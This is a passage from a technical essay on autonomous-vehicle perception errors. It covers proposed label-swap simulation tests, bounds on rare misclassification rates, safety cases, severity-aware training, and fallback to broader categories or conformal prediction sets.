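and 0 otherwise. With three labels, this triples the number of states. The values of $T_i$ have to come from labelled video, because a confusion matrix doesn't record which label came after which.

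The software in the Tempe crash discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed, so a chain for that car would also need the stored positions in its state. Without them, a label change would count as harmless whenever both labels led to the same move.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) builds a similar chain for an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its error rates come from 11,108 images, with the network's estimates of the plane's heading sorted into three classes. When the true heading was in the third class, the network mistook it for the first in 38% of images. It never mistook the second class for the third in 2,101 images, so the basic chain treats that error as impossible.

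They also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, to allow for the limited number of images. The intervals don't account for persistence, because the analysis assumes that the images are independent draws and that conditions stay the same.

The same assumption affects the safeguard they added. A check on the network accepted 82.1% of the images, and the system took another picture whenever the check rejected one. If the system gives up after three rejections in a row, and the rejections are independent, it would give up about 0.6% of the time. If glare on the taxiway causes the first rejection and is still there for the next two pictures, it could give up as much as 17.9% of the time.

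## What experiment would test the claim, and how much evidence does it need?

The most direct test is to change an object's label, keep everything else about it the same, and measure how much more harm the car does. Nobody seems to have published such a test for road users, so the design below is a proposal. Most of its parts come from experiments in which researchers corrupted a car's perception in other ways.

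### Swapping only the label

Before the first run, the testers publish the class tree, the pairs of classes they will swap and how they will measure harm. Otherwise they could move "cyclist" to another branch after seeing the results. They also write down what the car should do for each class in each scene, such as keep going, slow down or give way.

Next, testers need a closed-loop simulator such as nuPlan, which *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) used to test how well different motion predictors work with different planners. At every step, nuPlan can supply each road user as a box with a position and velocity, much as a perception system would. A tester can therefore change a road user's label without altering any images.

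Most recorded driving is too uneventful for a wrong label to matter. Bouzidi and colleagues looked for scenes in which the car and another road user would reach the point where their paths cross at nearly the same time. If they are $d_1$ and $d_2$ metres from that point and move at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, the measure is the smallest value during the scene of

$$\left|\frac{d_1}{v_1} - \frac{d_2}{v_2}\right|.$$

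A car 30 metres away approaching at 15 metres per second and a pedestrian 3 metres away approaching at 1.5 metres per second would both arrive in 2 seconds, so this is a good scene for the test.

Swapping classes can do harm only if the planner or the prediction program uses them. The classes also have to be fine enough for the comparison. The road users in nuPlan are vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, so comparing "car" with "bus" would require adding labels.

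Each scene then runs three times, with the correct label, a similar wrong one and a distant wrong one. For a pedestrian, these could be "pedestrian", "road worker" and "car". In other scenes, the object is a car and the wrong labels are "bus" and "pedestrian", because mistaking a pedestrian for a car can be more or less dangerous than the reverse. The object's true position, size and speed stay the same in all three runs. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) uses the same logic to find the cause of simulated crashes, replacing one component while holding the other influences fixed and checking whether the collision disappears.

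The two wrong labels must start at the same moment and last equally long. Several durations are worth testing, as is a version in which the label keeps changing, because relabelling contributed substantially to the Tempe crash. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) includes an example requirement that an object get a class within one second of detection and then keep it, which rules out such repeated changes. In a recorded street scene, a detector broke this rule by changing a cyclist's label to pedestrian within about a tenth of a second.

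When a swap causes a collision, the testers can look for the shortest swap that still causes one. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) did this for missed objects in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They hid a car from the planner for a whole run, then used a bisection search to find the shortest time they could hide it and still cause a collision.

### What to record

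The testers record collisions, impact speed, broken traffic rules and the smallest time to collision, which is the gap to the other road user divided by the closing speed. Counting only collisions would leave out near misses. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), hiding the vehicle ahead caused fewer collisions in stop-and-go traffic than on a highway, but the gap in stop-and-go traffic fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% of normal runs.

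A change of path is a poor substitute for these measures. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) added hazards to recorded scenes and found that some driving models changed their path a lot without safely avoiding the hazard.

For each measure, the testers subtract the result with the correct label from the result with the wrong one. The difference can be negative, because some errors make the car safer. Li and Yang give the example of an error in a traffic cone's position that raises the planner's confidence in braking, which was already the right decision.

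### Does distance still matter once the required action is known?

Comparing two labels in the same scene removes most of the influence of speed and distance, since both runs start from the same situation. The size of the effect can still depend on speed and distance, so the results should be split by both.

The collision comparison depends only on scenes in which exactly one of the two wrong labels caused a crash. Suppose that in 500 scenes the distant label alone caused a crash 12 times and the similar label alone did so twice. If the two labels were equally dangerous, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

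Running 10,000 scenes with pedestrians labelled "car" and "road worker" would estimate two cells of the cost matrix very precisely and leave the others empty. That would be good evidence about those particular labels, but the claim is about categories in general. A fair test needs dozens of class pairs, and the number of pairs limits what the test can show about semantic distance.

With enough pairs, the testers can fit a simple model of the added harm $K_{ij}$ when an object of class $i$ gets the label $j$:

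$$K_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\, d_{ij} + \gamma\, m_{ij} + \text{error}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the semantic distance, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the two classes require different actions and 0 otherwise. The other symbols are parameters to estimate. If $\beta$ is clearly positive when the model leaves out $m_{ij}$ but falls to about zero when it is included, distance was only a proxy for whether the required actions differ, and an engineer who knows the actions would not need the tree. If $\beta$ stays clearly positive with $m_{ij}$ included, distance adds some information beyond $m_{ij}$.

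The value of $m_{ij}$ must come from the list of required actions that the testers wrote in advance. If they used the car's actual movements instead, distance would inevitably look irrelevant, because two runs in which the car moves identically do the same harm. A yes-or-no value is rather crude for speed limits, where the difference between the required speeds would work better.

The testers should then list the pairs for which the distance is most wrong. Likely candidates are two speed limits, or the deer and the sofa. Real recordings can supply others. For example, *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021), the paper on the HAICU predictor, shows a pedestrian who was labelled as a car while waiting to cross less than 10 metres from the recording vehicle.

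Each of the three readings of the claim would fail on a different result:

| Reading | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Cross-category errors are worse on average | Within-category errors add at least as much harm per error |
| Cross-category errors do more harm in total | Within-category errors add at least as much harm altogether |
| Every cross-category error is worse than every within-category error | One within-category pair adds at least as much harm as one cross-category pair |

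The label swaps measure only how much harm each error does, so for the first two readings the testers also need a confusion matrix from the roads where the car will drive, to show how often each error occurs there. The differences also have to be larger than chance would explain. A small test can miss a real difference, so finding none would not refute the claim.

### What researchers have injected so far

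*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparable experiment, with 18,356 simulations of an automated car crossing a street on which five other vehicles had right of way. In about half of the simulations, the researchers corrupted the information that perception passed to the control software. The table compares the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one) in the corrupted runs with the odds in the normal runs.

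| Fault | Collision odds, normal = 1 |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 |
| Positions are rotated | 2.52 |
| A nonexistent vehicle appears | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.46 (could be chance) |

Missing a real vehicle was more than twice as bad as seeing one that wasn't there, which fits the usual pattern that understating danger is worse than overstating it. The effect also depended on the scene. When the fault concerned the third vehicle in the row, the collision odds fell to 0.24 times normal. Nascimento and colleagues mention confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist or a vehicle as a possible fault, but none of the faults they injected changed a label.

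Their results also show why matched runs are useful. The closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres in normal runs and 7.02 metres in runs where faults could occur. But judging by their variance figures, this drop was nearly the same whether the chance of a fault was 1% or 50%. When faults lasted to the end of the run, a 1% chance meant that 99 runs in 100 had no fault at all, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds are less suspect because they varied much more with the chance of a fault.

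*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers* reports that when the vehicle ahead on a highway vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision, and the smallest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. The Uber software did much the same each time it relabelled the pedestrian in Tempe, so a label swap might have a similar effect in a car with that design. A fourth run of each scene, with the object missing from perception, would show how a wrong label compares with a missed object.

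Other studies changed different properties. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, added noise to the size and position of other road users, and one planner's score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) injected errors in size, heading and speed, as well as missing obstacles, nonexistent obstacles and wrong traffic-light colours. A wrong colour is the closest of these to a wrong label, though it changes an object's state, not its class. Sadeghi and colleagues found errors that made planners fail even though standard perception scores stayed very high, but all the road users in their tests were cars.

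### Limits of the design

In real detectors, a wrong label usually occurs with other errors. A detector that mistakes a cyclist for a car may also draw too large a box or misjudge the speed. To separate these effects, the testers could take real errors from a detector's recordings and run four versions of each scene: no error, only the wrong label, only the wrong box and speed, and all of these errors together. Suppose the wrong label adds 2 units of harm, the wrong box and speed add 3, and all of them together add 9. Then 4 of the 9 units come from the interaction between the errors, and the label swap would not measure them.

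Simulators also differ from roads, and sometimes from each other. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that drives from simulated camera images. When the other vehicle moved the same way but the simulator drew it differently, the number of collision-free runs rose from 12 to 34 out of 54. The label swap avoids this rendering problem because the planner receives boxes instead of images.

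Bouzidi and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of other road users in simulation, which makes runs easy to compare. But a replayed driver doesn't react when the car in front brakes for no reason, so the simulator could show a rear-end crash that a real driver would have avoided. Tests of label swaps that overstate danger, such as labelling a car as a pedestrian, therefore also need simulated traffic that reacts.

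The experiment can't test an end-to-end system, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path, because there is no label to swap. Testers can only change what the camera sees. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compared the plans of six such systems with a pedestrian in view and with the pedestrian removed. In 787 of 4,428 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have reached them. Only 15 of those 787 plans changed to genuinely avoid the pedestrian once the pedestrian was in view. This suggests that the systems hardly responded to pedestrians, though it isn't a crash rate because they only made plans and never drove.

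*Fail2Drive* (2026) let its systems drive through scenes where the car had to slow down or stop, and changed the look or shape of the pedestrians, vehicles ahead and traffic signs. Three of the four systems were unaffected, but the fourth, SimLingo, committed stop infractions in 33% of scenarios, up from 6%. Such tests can show that an unfamiliar appearance is dangerous, but not whether the system mistook the object for something similar or something very different.

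### How many encounters does a rare confusion need?

A simulation can estimate how harmful a confusion is, but only tests of the real perception system can show how often it occurs. Suppose testers check $n$ independent encounters with pedestrians and never see the label "car". The true rate $p$ could still be above zero. The probability of seeing no confusions is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%:

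$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a single confusion. It takes more if the testers see any:

| Confusions seen | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
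| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

A system can easily meet the target and still fail the test. If its true confusion rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 78% chance of at least one confusion in 30,000 encounters. Testers also have to fix the number of encounters in advance, because if they keep adding encounters until the bound looks good enough, they will pass too many bad systems.

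Testing rare classes requires very long driving distances. If a test car met one police officer directing traffic every 1,000 km, it would have to drive 30 million km to collect 30,000 encounters. Checking many confusions at once requires even more encounters. Ten classes have 90 possible confusions, and to be 95% sure that all 90 bounds hold, the testers need about 75,000 encounters with each class instead of 30,000.

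Counting video frames as encounters makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. A pedestrian who is visible for 10 seconds at 30 frames per second appears in 300 frames, so 100 pedestrians yield 30,000 frames. But an error in one frame tends to persist in the next. If the classifier gets each pedestrian's 300 frames either all right or all wrong, the testers have only 100 independent results, and the upper bound on the error rate is 3% rather than 0.01%.

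Usually the truth lies somewhere in between. With $m$ frames per encounter and a correlation $r$ between errors in the same encounter, $n$ frames are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.1$, the 30,000 frames are worth about 970, which gives a bound of 0.3%. However, testers who have seen no errors can't estimate how errors are correlated, so the safe choice is to count each encounter once. Even separate encounters can be related, as with ten road workers on the same site in the same jackets.

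### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, set out a template that connects a perception system's errors to the car's crash rate. Its main idea is the hazardous misperception pattern, which combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in it. For each pattern, the probability of a crash is a product of three terms:

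$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{errors} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{errors, situation}).$$

In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h and brakes, but stops braking if perception loses the vehicle. They calculated that a 0.48-second interruption in braking, or 5 frames at 10 frames per second, could be enough to cause a crash. The tracking software drops a vehicle only after the detector has missed it for 9 frames in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of a possible 55.

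The evidence on missed frames came from a standard collection of lidar recordings:

| Scenes | Frames tested | Share missed | 99% bound on share missed | Bound on 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

The detector missed a smaller share of frames in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones, but the bound for crowded scenes is much worse because so few crowded frames were tested. Although crowded scenes are at most 4.3% of the total, they account for almost 90% of the combined bound. Testing as many crowded frames as ordinary ones would remove nearly all of their contribution if the share missed stayed the same. Engineers can therefore use a safety case to see where more data would help most.

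The final bound is 2.2 crashes per 10 million frames, or about one per 5,000 km at 40 km/h. That would be far too many for a real car, but several assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, Salay and colleagues assume that there is a stopped vehicle at every intersection and that every run with 14 misses ends in a crash.

They also assume that misses are independent, which is optimistic, as they acknowledge for unusual-looking cars. If every miss lasted for the whole approach, the bound for ordinary scenes would be 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times higher. Their method of calculating the bounds is also unreliable for very rare errors, because the margin for uncertainty shrinks to zero if the test finds no errors, a problem the 3/n rule avoids.

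The case study covers missed vehicles, but the template would work for wrong labels too. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating the last term of the product by injecting errors into simulated situations and counting the crashes. The label-swap experiment would make this estimate for each label confusion.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses close in front of the car once every 10 km. In tests, the system mislabels fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these pedestrians as cars, and 5% of such errors lead to a crash in simulation. The estimated crash rate is then at most 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.05 per km, or one crash in 2 million km. Suppose also that mislabeling a pedestrian as a road worker causes no crashes in 30,000 simulations, which puts the crash probability below 1 in 10,000. Even if the system made that error in 1% of encounters, the crash rate would be at most one in 10 million km. About 300 real encounters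 without that error would be enough to show that it occurs less than 1% of the time, while showing the 1 in 10,000 limit for "car" takes about 30,000.

These figures are invented and give every crash the same severity. Salay and colleagues suggest a parallel argument for each severity level where severity varies. A complete case also has to allow for crashes that fit none of the listed patterns.

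Two standards bear on such an argument. ISO 26262, the source of the earlier definitions of hazard and risk, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system working as designed, which can include a classifier mislabeling a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues drew on both, using a 2019 version of ISO 21448. ISO published a full edition of that standard in 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in 2024, so the template is older than the current guidance.

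## Can training or a fallback to a broader category make errors less harmful?

Engineers who know which confusions do the most harm can try to train the system to avoid them by penalizing them more heavily. They can also have the system give a broader category when it is unsure, such as "vehicle" instead of a guess between "bus" and "truck". A class tree can supply both the penalties and the broader categories, but neither will make a car safer unless the tree suits the decisions the car has to make.

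### Training with a table of penalties

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Reinforced Wasserstein Training*, studied semantic segmentation, the labelling of every pixel in an image. The standard training penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the true class. Suppose two networks each assign 0.6 to "car" for a pixel on a car, but one assigns the remaining 0.4 to "bus" and the other assigns it to "road". Both get a penalty of 0.51, although a vehicle that mistakes a car for open road may drive into it.

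Their replacement, the Wasserstein loss, is the cost of moving the network's probability from the wrong classes to the right one, with a table that sets the price of each move. In its simplest form it is

$$L = \sum_i s_i\, D_{i,j^*},$$

where $s_i$ is the probability that the network gave class $i$, $j^*$ is the true class and $D$ is the table of prices. If moving probability from "bus" to "car" costs 0.1 and moving it from "road" to "car" costs 0.75 (invented prices), the two networks now get penalties of 0.04 and 0.30. If the table held real harms, the loss would be the harm to expect from a system that picked its label at random using the network's probabilities.

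Earlier methods gave more weight to important true classes, so an error on a person counted more than an error on the sky. They didn't distinguish labelling a car "bus" from labelling it "road". The table does, because it sets a penalty for each pair of true and predicted classes. It can also set different penalties for an error and its reverse. Liu and colleagues think labelling a person as road should carry a larger penalty than labelling road as a person.

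An expert can fill in the table by hand, but Liu and colleagues preferred to have the training procedure calculate the values. The procedure averages the network's internal features over all the pixels of each class, and uses the distance between two classes' averages as the penalty for confusing them. It alternates between calculating these penalties and training a driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator. The program loses up to 1 point of reward for leaving its lane or the road, and up to 10 for a crash, depending on the crash's severity level in ISO 26262.

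Crashes therefore affect the table indirectly at most. The calculated penalties measure how differently the network represents two classes, not how much harm confusing them does. The distance between two classes is also the same in both directions, so distance alone can't make the penalty for labelling a person as road higher than the penalty for labelling road as a person.

Liu and colleagues did measure driving, but only in the simulator. The figures are average kilometres between collisions:

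| Collision with | Setting | Standard training | With Wasserstein training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Training town | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| Person | New town | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| Car | Training town | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Car | New town | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The paper attributes the safer driving around people to the heavier penalty for mislabelling them. But the distance driven between collisions with cars grew by a factor of five to seven, compared with two to three for people. The car also left its lane less often. Its driving seems to have improved in general, perhaps partly because the network had an extra round of training.

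Another test put the network into a separate driving system. The system drove 12.4 km per collision with standard training, 15.7 km with extra weight on important classes and 20.7 km with the Wasserstein loss. Dividing the total distance by these figures gives only two or three collisions for each version, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

On real street photographs from the Cityscapes collection, the Wasserstein loss hardly improved on weighting the important classes. One network's average overlap with the correct regions was 57.0 out of 100 with standard training, 65.7 with the weights and 65.9 with the Wasserstein loss. Liu and colleagues concede that such scores can't show the benefit of their method, and add a chart of the labels that one network gave to cars. With the Wasserstein loss, more of the wrong labels were related classes such as "truck" or "bus". It is not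 yet known whether that change would prevent a crash on a real road.

### Falling back to a broader category

Suppose a classifier gives an object a probability of 0.50 for "bus", 0.45 for "truck" and 0.05 for "pedestrian". The best single guess is wrong half the time, but "vehicle" has a probability of 0.95. A system with a fallback reports "vehicle" and stops there. (The correction of Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates and the coarse-then-fine network of Ma and colleagues both go on to pick an exact class.)

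In *Hierarchical Insights*, Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker (2024) trained a network that can fall back to broader categories when labelling lidar points from street scenes. Their tree goes from ordinary labels to broader groups, then to "static" and "dynamic", and finally to "any". In one scene, an ordinary network labelled a nearby child with a scooter as vegetation, while theirs answered "dynamic". The "dynamic" label is much more useful to a planner because it at least indicates that the object may move.

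It is harder to measure how much more useful a correct broad label is. Dreissig and colleagues score the overlap with the correct labels and give partial credit for a correct broad label. When broad labels earned full credit, their network scored 68.7 out of 100 and the ordinary one 58.8. With no credit, their network scored slightly below the others, and it overtook them once a correct broad label earned about 0.3 of the credit for an exact one. But a network that answered "any" for every point would score 100 with full credit. The right amount of credit depends on what the planner can do with a broad label.

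For a fallback to be safe, the planner needs an action that works for every class in the category. If $G$ is the category and $c(i,a)$ is the harm to expect from action $a$ when the object is of class $i$, the quantity to check is

$$\min_a \max_{i \in G} c(i,a),$$

the worst harm that could follow from the most cautious available action. If this is small, the planner doesn't need to know the exact class. Whether it is small depends on the decision as well as the category:

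| Reported category | Decision | Response that suits every member |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | How much room to leave a bus or truck in moving traffic | Enough for the larger one |
| Snake | Whether to pick it up | Treat it as venomous |
| Snake | Which antivenom to give | None |
| Container | Whether to pour a drink from it | Don't pour |
| Traffic sign | How fast to drive | None |

The label "snake" is specific enough for a hiker but not for a doctor treating a snakebite. The label "traffic sign" is almost no help to a car, even if the classifier is certain of it, because the category includes stop signs and speed limit signs for both 30 and 80.

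The tree can also force the system to give a much vaguer label than necessary. If "cyclist" is under "vehicle" and "pedestrian" is under "person", a classifier that can't distinguish the two has to fall back to "road user", which also includes buses.

### Passing on every class that is still likely

*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) avoids this problem by giving the planner a credible set instead of a category. A credible set is the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to a chosen level, such as 95%. The planner then picks an action that is safe for every class in the set.

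In their example, the picture shows a person walking beside a bicycle, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.55 to "cyclist", 0.40 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "car". The top label is wrong, but the 95% credible set, "cyclist" and "pedestrian", includes the right one. Suppose the losses are similar to those in the earlier worked example. Carrying on has a loss of 100 if the object is a pedestrian and 0 if it is a cyclist or a car, and slowing down always has a loss of 1.

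A planner that receives only "cyclist" carries on. With the credible set, the worst outcome of carrying on is 100, compared with 1 for slowing down, so the car slows down.

The action is guaranteed to be safe at least 95% of the time if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 40% of the objects it gives a 0.40 probability of being a pedestrian are pedestrians. An overconfident network might give "cyclist" a probability of 0.97 in the same picture, and the credible set would then contain only that wrong class. If the 95% sets contain the true class only 80% of the time, the planner will lack the guarantee's protection in 20% of cases instead of at most 5%.

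The drawback is unnecessary caution. Suppose a car passes 1,000 objects, "pedestrian" is in the credible set for 100 of them, and 20 of those are pedestrians. If the car slows down for all 100, it does so unnecessarily 80 times. Salay and Czarnecki accept this drawback and propose that a slower reasoning process narrow down the classes when there is time.

They also point out that there may be no action safe for every class in the set. If a car can't tell whether a sign shows 30 or 80 and another vehicle is close behind, slowing down sharply and continuing at high speed could both be dangerous. They suggest that engineers may be able to rule out such cases if the vehicle operates under narrow enough conditions.

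Another weakness of a fixed 95% level is that it ignores how much harm a mistake would do. If the probabilities in the example change to 0.60 for "cyclist", 0.36 for "car" and 0.04 for "pedestrian", the credible set is "cyclist" and "car", so the vehicle carries on. But the expected loss from carrying on is 0.04 × 100 = 4, compared with 1 for slowing down. The set leaves out "pedestrian" because that class is unlikely, even though it is the reason slowing down is the better choice.

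However, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the action with the best worst case over such a set is optimal. The proof is for a decision maker who wants the best outcome she can guarantee with a chosen probability, such as 95%, regardless of how bad outcomes are in the other 5%. That aim may suit someone who needs a reliable result most of the time, but it seems a poor fit for a car that will meet thousands of pedestrians.

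*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives a rule that also allows for the true class lying outside the set. In the example, the classes outside the set could have a combined probability of up to 5%. Carrying on could therefore have an expected loss of up to 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the car should slow down. With these losses, it would slow down for every 95% set, so the set would not affect the decision. A set without "pedestrian" could justify carrying on only if its level were at least 99%.

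### How large do the sets get?

Conformal prediction produces sets of classes that contain the true class at a guaranteed rate, called the coverage, even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated. The engineer takes, say, 999 labelled images that the network didn't train on. For each one, she calculates 1 minus the probability that the network gave the true class. For 95% coverage, she sorts these scores and takes the 950th smallest. If that is 0.92, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.08. The guarantee holds on average if the new images come from the same mix as the 999.

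That average can hide misses concentrated in one action. Suppose a car makes 1,000 decisions, slowing down 900 times and carrying on 100 times. Coverage of 95% allows 50 sets to omit the true class, and all 50 could be among the 100 times the car carried on. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, give the example of surgery, whose risks can disappear in an average over safer treatments. Their method requires the chosen coverage for each action separately. In tests that included medical diagnosis, they report fewer misses for each action than with earlier methods, with competitive utility.

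Researchers have also combined conformal prediction with class trees, mainly so that people can read the results more easily. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, compared three kinds of answer. One could be any set of classes, one had to be a single node of the tree (a class or a category), and one could combine up to three nodes. All of them reached the target of 90% coverage. The table shows how many classes the average answer contained:

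| Images | Classes in total | Any set of classes | Up to three nodes | One node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 3.6 | 20.3 | 44.7 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 | 1,000 | 44.1 | 389.7 | 520.9 |

When an answer was restricted to one node of the tree, it had to include over half of all the plant species. For a photograph of bird's-foot trefoil, the only node that worked was the top one, which covers all 1,000 species. With three nodes, the answer was trefoil, wild tulip or lesser celandine, which look alike in photographs but aren't closely related. Falling back to a broader category works badly when the classifier confuses species that look alike but the tree groups species by descent.

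den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, let the answer mix classes and categories freely, and look for a compromise between a short list and a specific one. On ImageNet, with a target of 98% coverage, their average answer had 3.7 entries instead of the 11.0 labels of ordinary conformal prediction. But those 3.7 entries covered about 86 classes, nearly eight times as many. They describe the cost in covered classes as moderate, which may be fair for a person browsing photographs. A planner that needs an action safe for everything on the list would much rather have the 11 labels.

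They also report that annotators preferred the hierarchical answer for 71% of the images. This is weak evidence, because the annotators were the researchers themselves and could usually tell which answer came from their own method.

The most recent results limit tree distance instead of coverage. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), a CIFAR-100 classifier answers with an exact class, a superclass of five classes or "any of the 100". A wrong exact class has a loss of 0.5 if it is in the right superclass and 1 if it is not. A wrong superclass has a loss of 0.5, and "any of the 100" is never wrong. With the average loss limited to 0.10, answers contained an average of 19.4 classes with the standard method and 17.0 with the improved one.

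With a limit of 0.02, the standard method's average answer contained 55 of the 100 classes. An answer can contain only 1, 5 or 100 classes, so the method must have answered "any" for more than half of the images. Much of this comes from using only 50 images to set the threshold. The method adds a safety margin of 1 to the total loss on those images, and the sum can be at most 51 × 0.02 = 1.02, so no mistakes are allowed. With 1,000 images the limit would be 20.02, which allows a total loss of 19. More data would therefore help a lot, but the guarantee would still apply only to distance in a tree.

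Using a separate set for each level of the tree can also produce contradictions. *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026), which identifies computers' operating systems from network data, warns that a set can include a class while the set one level up excludes its category. A car's perception system could, for example, include "pedestrian" in one set but exclude "person" from the set above it.

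Groups of classes that call for the same action would suit a planner better than the branches of a category tree. People who read prediction sets also need the risk for each label, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the sets don't give it. A doctor who receives "mole or melanoma" can't tell whether the probability of melanoma is 6% or 60%.

### Are plausible errors harder to notice?

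Training that moves errors closer to the truth may also make them harder for people and monitoring software to notice, because the errors look more reasonable. Someone watching a car's display would probably question the label "vegetation" on a child, but might not question "adult".

If an uncaught error causes harm $K$ and people catch it in time with probability $q$, the expected harm is $K(1-q)$. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a cross-category error causes 30 units of harm and people catch it 90% of the time, while a within-category error causes 10 units and people catch it 20% of the time. The expected harm is 3 units for the cross-category error and 8 for the within-category error, so the milder error can do more harm on average if people catch it less often.

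Some automatic checks probably miss errors between similar classes. A speed check will catch a "pedestrian" moving at 80 km/h, but not a bus labelled as a truck. The lidar check on sign shapes that Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed can't distinguish between two round speed-limit signs. Salay and Czarnecki mention a design by Jha, Rushby and Shankar in which a slower process intervenes when the system's predictions are badly wrong. The safety argument for this design has to rule out systematic errors that don't cause large prediction errors, and a wrong label that predicts nearly the same movement as the right one would cause only a small one.

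Checks on the classifier's own uncertainty could catch errors between similar classes but miss cross-category ones. Similar classes often get similar probabilities, such as 0.50 for "bus" and 0.45 for "truck", and a monitor can easily flag such a small gap. It would miss a cross-category error in which the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of 0.99.

The incidents described earlier are too few to settle this question. Security staff caught the error about the crisp packet, but a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus, though perhaps because of the bus's signals.

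Human review also helps less if people and machines make the same mistakes. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 object in 100 and a reviewer checks every label. If the reviewer misses 10% of the errors, 1 wrong label in 1,000 gets through. If people tend to make the same errors as the classifier, and the reviewer misses 80% of them, 8 in 1,000 get through. Salay and Czarnecki recommend measuring how far a classifier's decisions agree with people's on individual images, as evidence that it works in a similar way. High agreement could also mean that a human reviewer will miss many of the classifier's errors.

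A direct test would show reviewers labelled images that contain both kinds of error, matched for how clearly the object is visible, and record which errors they catch and how long they take. Time matters because noticing a wrong speed limit after ten seconds is too late if the car has already sped up.
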